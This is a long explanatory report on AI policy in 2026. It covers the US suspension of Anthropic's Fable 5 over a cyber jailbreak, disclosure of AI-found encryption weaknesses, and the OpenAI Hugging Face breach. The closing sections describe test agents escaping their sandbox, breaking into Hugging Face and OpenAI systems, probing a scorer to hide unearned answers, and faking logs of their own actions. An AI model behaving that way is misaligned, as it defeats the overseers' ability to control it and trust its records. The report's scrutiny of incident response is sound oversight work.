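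A ban by nationality is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because the jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, pointed out that hackers already buy American identities to reach restricted models. But officials had first demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. They probably settled on nationality because the law they had available was an export law, which deals with foreigners.

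### A new use of export law

The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Just Security reports that it has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Harvard Law Review reports that the government did not publish the letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

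According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Under a "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

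The law firm Mayer Brown considers several parts of the restriction new. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. A bill now in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department doesn't yet have that power. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given what the models can reportedly do, but it found no precedent for using that concern to restrict all foreigners worldwide, including citizens of allied countries.

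Lawfare called the legal framework "at least facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

### What Amazon had found

The public learned about the evidence mostly from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

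Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists for the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

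If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, wanted its product available again, and described the results without the prompts or code needed to repeat them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

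More than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. If the experts are right, the order protected very little, but defenders also lost less, since many of the signatories already used other models for the same job.

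Officials made a somewhat different argument. One told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that the government needed time to harden its own systems against models at that level. This argument was about what Fable 5 could do with its safeguards completely removed, while Anthropic's tests were about what this particular jailbreak had unlocked. The disagreement is over whether a narrow jailbreak was a sign that somebody would soon find a broad one. Anthropic said no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber skills. But it also said that someone would probably find one eventually, which is the best point in the government's favour.

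Outsiders could not judge how soon that might be. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, or may have thought the model too dangerous even with strong safeguards. CAISI had been told to stop publishing its model assessments, so the public had only Kessler's and Anthropic's descriptions of its work.

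### Defenders and allies without the tool

The order also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, two people familiar with the matter told Defense One. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said the agency's red teams lost the authority to use Mythos that they had received through Project Glasswing. The NSA may still have been able to use earlier versions. It had reportedly pressed for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, and it had reviewed Amazon's evidence, so it helped bring about a restriction that disrupted its own work.

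Allied governments had no warning. IBTimes UK reports that agencies, banks and large firms in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, lost access overnight. So did UK AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Allies could still use Mythos Preview, which limited the damage to their defences, but their loss of confidence may last longer. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said that every nation would now ask what it needed "to achieve sovereignty".

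UK AISI had regained access to Mythos 5 by July, when the model attacked a real software project during the institute's tests. Officials could fairly cite that incident as a reason for caution about the model, but it had not yet happened in June. The incident was also discovered because a foreign testing body had access to the model.

### How the restriction ended

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and to foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He named the partners in an annex to the letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it was the version with more safeguards. It was meant for anyone who signed up, while the government could check the names on a short list of Mythos 5 partners.

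On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

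It's hard to tell which of these changed officials' minds. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic's efforts had "yielded significant progress", but they found it unclear what steps the company had been required to take. Axios reports that he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards, but he didn't elaborate. Other developers could not learn from this what they would have to do to avoid a similar order. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the pathway in Trump's executive order, which is nominally a voluntary framework.

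### The separate quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which wanted a contract letting it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, which kept its models out of military work. The administration also told all federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

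That dispute was about how the military could use Claude, while the June order restricted who else could use two new models. The government also relied on different legal powers, and Lawfare thought its position was much weaker in the Pentagon case. The two disputes overlapped at the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department and was using Mythos Preview in April despite the designation. That month the White House was also negotiating wider federal use of the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

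Herrera and Nolan report that the quarrel had left some of Trump's technology officials hostile to Anthropic. This doesn't show that the June order was a punishment. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in the company and had little to gain from hurting it. But the government had published no standard that applied to every developer, so it couldn't easily show that it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

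### Acting before publishing the evidence

The government's strongest argument for acting first is that describing a jailbreak that still works is dangerous. Fable 5 was open to the public, and a published account of the technique would have reached attackers. Officials could also undo a mistaken shutdown within days, but nobody can take back stolen data. Judge Warren reasoned similarly in 1979 when he stopped *The Progressive* from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb.

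A shutdown does some lasting harm, though. Defenders would have used those 18 days to find flaws, so some flaws stayed open longer. The argument also doesn't justify withholding the evidence from Anthropic, which had already heard about the jailbreak from Amazon. And it became much weaker on 30 June, when the new classifier was ready and a description of the old technique would have done little to help an attacker.

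On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. Their letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them by the same standard. The members offered to meet in a classified setting if necessary.

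Officials could publish some of this even while a jailbreak still works. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. If officials had published their own scores on 12 June, attackers would have learned very little, and outside experts could have seen which part of Anthropic's account the government disputed.

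## Encryption weaknesses disclosed to the government in private

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had privately told the US government about weaknesses in encryption systems in use. It did not name the companies or the systems. Whoever knows about such a weakness may have to keep it secret for much longer than a jailbreak, because organisations need years to replace their encryption, whereas Anthropic trained a classifier against the Fable 5 jailbreak in less than three weeks.

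### How coordinated disclosure works

Someone who finds a flaw in software can publish it, sell it, keep it, or tell the people who can repair it. Coordinated disclosure means telling those people first and the public later. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder reproduces the flaw and writes a report that lets someone else confirm it.
2. The finder sends the report privately to whoever maintains the software. If the flaw affects many products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all the makers.
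3. The maintainer confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
4. The two sides settle when the details will come out. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, normally allows 90 days.
5. The maintainer writes and tests a patch.
6. The maintainer releases the patch with a public notice, and the finder publishes the details then or a little later.

The deadline stops a company from ignoring the report indefinitely. But a patch also reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program and see what changed.

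Even a vague warning can be enough for an expert to work out a flaw. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that turns website names into network addresses. Software makers prepared patches in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate publicly about the details, which he planned to present in August. Within two weeks of the release, one of them had guessed the flaw, knowing only that it existed and roughly where to look.

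This procedure often works poorly for encryption weaknesses. A company can patch a programming mistake in its own encryption software, but a weakness in the mathematics of an algorithm affects every product that uses it, and the makers all have to switch to a different algorithm. Switching also doesn't protect messages that a spy has already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that intelligence agencies store encrypted data in the hope of reading it years later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

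### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Government agencies also find flaws, but they have a reason not to report them, because they can use the flaws to spy on foreign networks. American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a flaw. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017.

An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to the process. The other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it, and their experts then try to agree on whether to disclose it. If they can't, a board decides. Its members come from agencies that include the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the CIA and the NSA. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence against how many people use the product and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. It also considers the effects on companies and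 allies. If the board chooses disclosure, the product's maker should normally hear about the flaw within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The NSA acts as the secretariat, and the charter also makes it responsible for submitting weaknesses in any cryptography it has approved. So the same agency tells the US military which encryption to trust, handles reports that this encryption is weak, and works to break other countries' encryption. Its experiments with Mythos, which Defense One (2026) describes, serve both defence and attack.

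The argument for combining the two roles is that people who break codes know best which codes will resist attack, and that an agency with both roles can weigh exploiting a flaw against getting it fixed. The danger is that it overrates the option it knows best. According to press accounts, the NSA exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen its attack tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when attackers used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

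The public can't judge whether the intelligence from those years was worth it, because the benefits are secret. An unclassified report for 2023 gave the number of flaws the government had disclosed, 39, but not the number it had kept secret.

The process governs what the government does with its own knowledge. It doesn't stop a company from warning everyone about a flaw it discovered. It isn't publicly known whether the December 2026 findings went through the process, or whether the NSA may use them in the meantime.

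### The review of cryptography papers around 1980

The NSA once tried to see cryptographic discoveries before the public did. In the 1970s, university researchers were publishing powerful new encryption methods, including RSA, which still protects much of the internet. In 1977, an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing such work could break export law. The following year, the government placed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one from the computer scientist George Davida, and withdrew both after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted legal limits on publication because he worried that open research would expose American codes and help other countries improve theirs.

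At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group in 1980. The group preferred a voluntary trial to a law, and set out the terms in February 1981. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to change, delay or withdraw a paper. An author who objected could turn to an advisory committee of five people with clearances, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the restraints were unnecessary and would harm research on protecting privacy.

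Some authors did submit papers for prior review, but the arrangement depended on voluntary cooperation. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Someone gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online, and the government took no action. Prior review never became a normal part of cryptographic research.

Open review has worked well since then. In April 2024 the Shanghai researcher Yilei Chen claimed to have found a quantum attack on lattice problems, which underlie most of the planned new encryption standards. Other experts found an error in eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. A government that received the paper in private might have found the error just as quickly, but everyone else would have had to trust its conclusion.

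Voluntary secrecy may hold better in 2026 than it did in the 1980s. The NSA then had to persuade academics at many universities, while the discoveries now come from a few companies that already work with the agency. But their competitors' models are improving too. If open-weight models catch up in mathematics as quickly as they do in hacking, secrecy might keep a weakness hidden for less than a year.

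### The clearinghouse and the autumn outages

AI also finds ordinary software flaws faster than people can repair them. In June 2026 Trump ordered the creation of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Such a clearinghouse can collect reports from many finders, remove duplicates and pass the rest to people who can fix the flaws. Publishing the number of reports received and flaws repaired would let outsiders judge its work without exposing any flaw. A clearinghouse would be less useful for a weakness in an algorithm, which no single maker can repair.

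Faster repair can also cause outages. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, an article from the Wall Street Journal, reports that patches for flaws that AI had found caused a string of outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. If each hurried patch had a 1 percent chance of causing a serious outage (an invented figure), an organisation that installed ten would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one, and an organisation that installed 100 would have a 63 percent chance. Testing each patch for longer would lower the risk but leave the flaw open in the meantime.

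Democrats, who will take control of Congress in January, complained that the administration had been slow to explain the outages clearly and at times too deferential to technology companies. The administration could have had good reasons for waiting. Engineers may need days to find the cause, and officials shouldn't name an organisation that has removed a patch to get its systems running again, because it is once more open to attack. But they could still say which update had failed and how to install it safely, since attackers can study a patch once it is released and other organisations need to know whether to delay installing it.

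The White House has since replaced Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. A person familiar with the change told the Journal that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Cairncross's office was one of the three that signed the statement about encryption on 2 December.

### What Anthropic published

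On 30 November, two days before the official warnings, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is supposed to replace today's encryption. The papers reported results found by unreleased Claude models.

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different hard problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both. Nobody has built one yet, but NIST published replacements in 2024. Two of these, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break them, an attacker has to recover a hidden point from data that includes small random errors.

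The replacements take up more space. According to *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025), agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with one version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve method. To keep the keys reasonably small, the designers used "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns might also help an attacker.

Anthropic's main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems. Its running time is quasi-polynomial when the problems grow in a certain way, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Quasi-polynomial time grows much more slowly than an exponential, but faster than any fixed power of the problem size. Such a method can be faster than the alternatives on huge problems but much slower at the sizes used in practice.

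In an invented example, an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. The new attack needs far more steps than the old one at n = 256 (2⁵¹² versus 2²⁵⁶), but far fewer at n = 4,096 (2¹⁷²⁸ versus 2⁴⁰⁹⁶).

The new attack is infeasible at the sizes used in practice. A panel of 21 researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, estimated that breaking the standards this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Root.cz gives a consistent figure, reporting that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a 302-digit number, would not be enough for the smallest versions.

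Anthropic said that the result made it less confident in structured lattices in the long run, though it still considers the two standards among the strongest available. The other three papers made it more confident in unstructured lattices, which are slower. The review group expects others to improve the attack soon. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the group recommended continuing the move to the new standards and combining schemes based on different mathematics. It also asked NIST to standardise more varied alternatives.

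The review wasn't entirely independent of Anthropic, which had shown drafts to several panel members. However, anyone can now read the papers, and Anthropic released versions of the main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, noted that such findings are still hard to verify because they concern machines that don't exist.

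The announcement went badly. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about an upcoming breakthrough that would not endanger deployed systems. Two days later an Anthropic engineer linked to the panel's new website, and people online began to speculate that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had an advance copy, reassured people that the result did not affect Bitcoin. He later asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). A brief statement from Anthropic that no current system was at risk would have prevented much of the alarm without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

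### The warnings of 2 December

The NSA said that AI companies had told the government about new findings that weaken "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called these findings, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption. They had assessed the situation with the technology companies involved, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

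That evening OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle said they "strongly support" the government's guidance, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* also lists SpaceX. The companies' statement gave no details of the discoveries.

A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who said his company had been briefed, also called it a completely separate matter. Some readers had assumed that the NSA meant Anthropic's papers, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the two. The NSA's advice supports the official's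 and Prince's account. The agency still recommends the lattice standards, as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*, and it would make little sense to rush people towards algorithms that had just become weaker.

This suggests that the secret discovery concerns older encryption. Prince advised people to treat anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves as affected, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports two possible explanations from the investor Nic Carter. Somebody might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, or the NSA might be worried about lattices after all.

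Neither shows that anyone has broken RSA. The NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change, which it would be unlikely to do if RSA had been broken. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, goes well beyond what the agency said.

### Can both official statements be true?

A discovery can weaken an algorithm a great deal without making it breakable. Experts usually estimate that breaking 2,048-bit RSA takes about 2¹¹² steps. A machine that performed a quintillion steps a second would need roughly 165 million years. If an AI model found a method a million times faster, the same machine would still need more than 150 years. Cryptographers would consider this an extraordinary result, and a careful agency would start replacing RSA, but banks would not be at immediate risk.

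The statements were also written for different readers. The NSA's was mainly for people who protect military and intelligence secrets, some of which must stay secret for decades, while the joint statement was about the encryption everyone uses. The joint statement ruled out only a threat that was both "immediate and widespread". It left open a threat that was immediate for a few unusual systems, or one that was widespread but years away. IBTimes UK reported that the danger was "neither immediate nor widespread", which is more reassuring than what the agencies wrote.

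The two statements are consistent, but partly because they are vague. Neither gives a date, a probability or a level of confidence, which American intelligence analysts are supposed to provide for their judgements.

Some of the urgency predates the discoveries, because an executive order of June 2026 had already set deadlines for federal agencies. According to Matishak and Martin, the most important systems must adopt new methods for agreeing on keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, and the rest have until 2035. On 1 October the NSA announced new measures to carry out the order, and the only threat it mentioned was quantum computing. Keenan Skelly, who runs the firm Divergent Labs, said that the December guidance listed the same algorithms as before and that only the timeline had changed (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

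### What remains secret

This is what the public could learn by 4 December:

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Which companies made the discoveries? | More than one; an official declined to name them |
| Which encryption is weaker? | "Some" systems now in use; Prince's advice points to RSA and elliptic curves |
| How much faster is an attack? | No figure |
| Does it need a quantum computer? | No official answer |
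| Who checked the findings? | The agencies and the companies involved; no named outside reviewers |
| Who else knows? | Cloudflare, at least in part; no list of those briefed |
| When will the details come out? | No date |

The case for withholding the method is strong, because attackers could use it on data they have already stolen and nobody can switch all the affected systems quickly. Withholding the algorithm's name may also be justified, since a rival with a good model could tell it to look for the same weakness, much as Kaminsky's colleague found the flaw in 2008. But Prince's advice has already pointed everyone to RSA and elliptic curves, so officials now protect less by not naming the algorithm.

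The agencies could answer some of the other questions with little downside. They could name independent cryptographers who had checked the work, set a date to review the need for secrecy, and say whether the NSA had agreed not to exploit the discovery while others repaired their systems.

The companies could also prove that they have a practical attack without revealing their method. RSA Laboratories once published a set of very large numbers for anyone to factor. A company could publish the factors of one that nobody else had managed to factor, and anyone could check them by multiplication. If its attack were still too slow to run, the company could instead publish a hash of its paper now, which would let others confirm later that it had not changed the text.

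Prince's company, Cloudflare, moved its deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027 and aims to convert most critical systems by the end of March. Its willingness to spend money on an earlier schedule is more convincing than a warning alone. Still, Cloudflare sells internet security, and outsiders can't tell whether they would have made the same decision with the same information.

### What people can do with the warning

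Ordinary users can do little except install updates, which will bring the new encryption to their phones and browsers. Organisations must decide when to switch. A common rule of thumb, from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, adds the years that data must stay secret to the years needed to replace the encryption. If the total is longer than the time until someone can break the current encryption, the organisation is already late. For example, a hospital that must keep records private for 20 years and needs four years to switch would be late if an attack arrived within 24 years.

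The official statements include no estimate of when an attack might come, but the hospital doesn't need an exact date to know it should start changing its encryption. A shop that needs its data to stay secret for only a few weeks can take longer to change its encryption, but it also has to consider signatures. If attackers could forge the signature on a software update, they could get malicious code onto the shop's machines, and keeping old data secret would not prevent that.

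Post-quantum protection is much more common for internet traffic than for the certificates that identify websites. About 70 percent of internet traffic in Britain already has it, Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC said, according to WSVN. But among the certificates that the security firm Artemis sees at its customers, 95 percent still use 2,048-bit RSA and none are post-quantum, its chief executive told gHale. The figures probably don't conflict, because a connection can use a quantum-resistant key while the website's certificate still relies on RSA. Artemis's customers may also be unusual.

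An organisation can start by listing where it uses encryption and asking its suppliers when they will switch to new methods. It can first protect the secrets it must keep longest, ideally by using an old and a new method together so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA advises organisations to isolate and monitor any systems they cannot fix immediately. Owners of devices that check their software with keys fixed at the factory may have to replace the hardware.

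Without the missing details, organisations have more difficulty deciding how much to spend on replacing their encryption faster. A bank that does so in six months instead of three years has less time to test the changes, which is a reasonable concern after the autumn outages. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, and recommended "a measured approach" for most others. Companies that received briefings can base their schedules on what the AI models found, while others have to guess from how fast those companies move.

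## Incident reporting after the Hugging Face breach

The companies that told the government about weak encryption in 2026 knew what they had found, but a developer may not know that its AI system has broken into someone else's computers, and the victim may not know whose system it was. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were responsible.

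### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or talk to one another. They found ways to do both, and left messages on a server that was there to supply software packages. Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date (2026) | What people knew or did |
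|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test and the message board, and advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the package server. They rebuild it and report a flaw to its maker, JFrog |
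| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to strange activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and tells Hugging Face |
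| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. If Hugging Face had that name by 16 July, a channel for asking other companies whether they recognised it might have saved several days.

Knowledge was also scattered inside OpenAI. One team saw the message board in May and the responders saw it in June, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't grasp its importance in early July. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

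### What OpenAI told others

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI told Hugging Face roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI hadn't made the connection for nearly all of that time, and it told Hugging Face on the day it did.

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July was prompt but incomplete. Its staff had noticed activity in the company's own systems three days after Hugging Face's announcement, but OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which readers could easily take to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack. OpenAI also left out the warnings of May and June, and added only a week later that the agents had used accounts on four other services. However, it had called its findings preliminary, and publishing an early statement and correcting it later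 is better than saying nothing for a month.

Hugging Face was more forthcoming, although it was the victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described how the attacker got in, admitted that the attacker had reached some internal data and credentials, and said that the company had gone to law enforcement. At the end of July, the company published a technical timeline that Willison called "extremely detailed". Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

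Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed on the incident by 23 July, according to an official cited in Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The official did not give the date of the briefing or say who gave it. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI to brief them too. Their letter, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), cites only OpenAI's public statement and news articles. State officials went further. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents.

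### What the August reports added

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the missed warnings described in OpenAI's report. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets. During earlier training, OpenAI had sometimes accidentally rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in this way.

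METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published an outside investigation the same day. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

METR also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they feared the scorer would detect that they hadn't earned them properly. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't built that check into the scorer. The finding corrected the accepted account, which OpenAI gave in July, that the models broke in to get the solutions to their test.

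The difference affects what a developer should fix, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents trying to fool the examiner. These agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small successful fakes. Investigators of the next incident therefore can't assume the logs are accurate.

### What the investigators could and couldn't see

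Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They took no payment apart from free computing credits. Their access went well beyond what a reader of OpenAI's report gets, but it had firm limits:

| They had | They didn't have |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' written reasoning | The model that drove most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away |
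| The contents of the main message board | Direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's own report before publication |
| Seven agreed questions about the agents | Permission to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the damage |

Independent investigators therefore didn't examine why OpenAI's staff had let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but the public has only OpenAI's account of that work.

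The seven questions also left out how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators can be thorough only if they can run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR got most of the transcripts and some interviews, but not the main model or the training data.

The first set of transcripts was also too small. OpenAI had chosen about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in a draft that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader one. The investigators estimate that they eventually received a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

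Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), too much for the investigators to read themselves, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught several of its mistakes and say they can't rule out that it deceived them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. In return, they could state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't disclose, and they wrote that it hadn't. Readers of a declassified summary rarely get such a statement from anyone outside the agency that wrote it, and it would have been hard to obtain one for the Iraq white paper.

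The investigators also acknowledge their dependence on OpenAI. They write that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not need an invitation, and so would have less reason to worry about this.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt its staff gave the agents and, unlike Hugging Face's report, includes no code. Leaving out code can protect other users of a flawed product until its maker has fixed it. The prompt for a hacking test probably wouldn't help an attacker much, and publishing it could show whether the instructions contributed to the breach, as a faulty prompt did in UK AISI's tests.

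An outside research group, Parse, also investigated without an invitation and published its own reconstruction on 25 September, according to the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of AI failures. OpenAI said the findings matched activity it was already investigating.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack came to light quickly because the victim noticed it and disclosed it. A second case took much longer to emerge. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's systems accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. A hearing followed in October.

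The Australian government therefore got notice 84 days after the access. As with Hugging Face, most of that time passed before OpenAI knew. But OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, whereas it told the government at least ten days after discovering the access, and as many as 40 days after if it made the discovery at the start of August.

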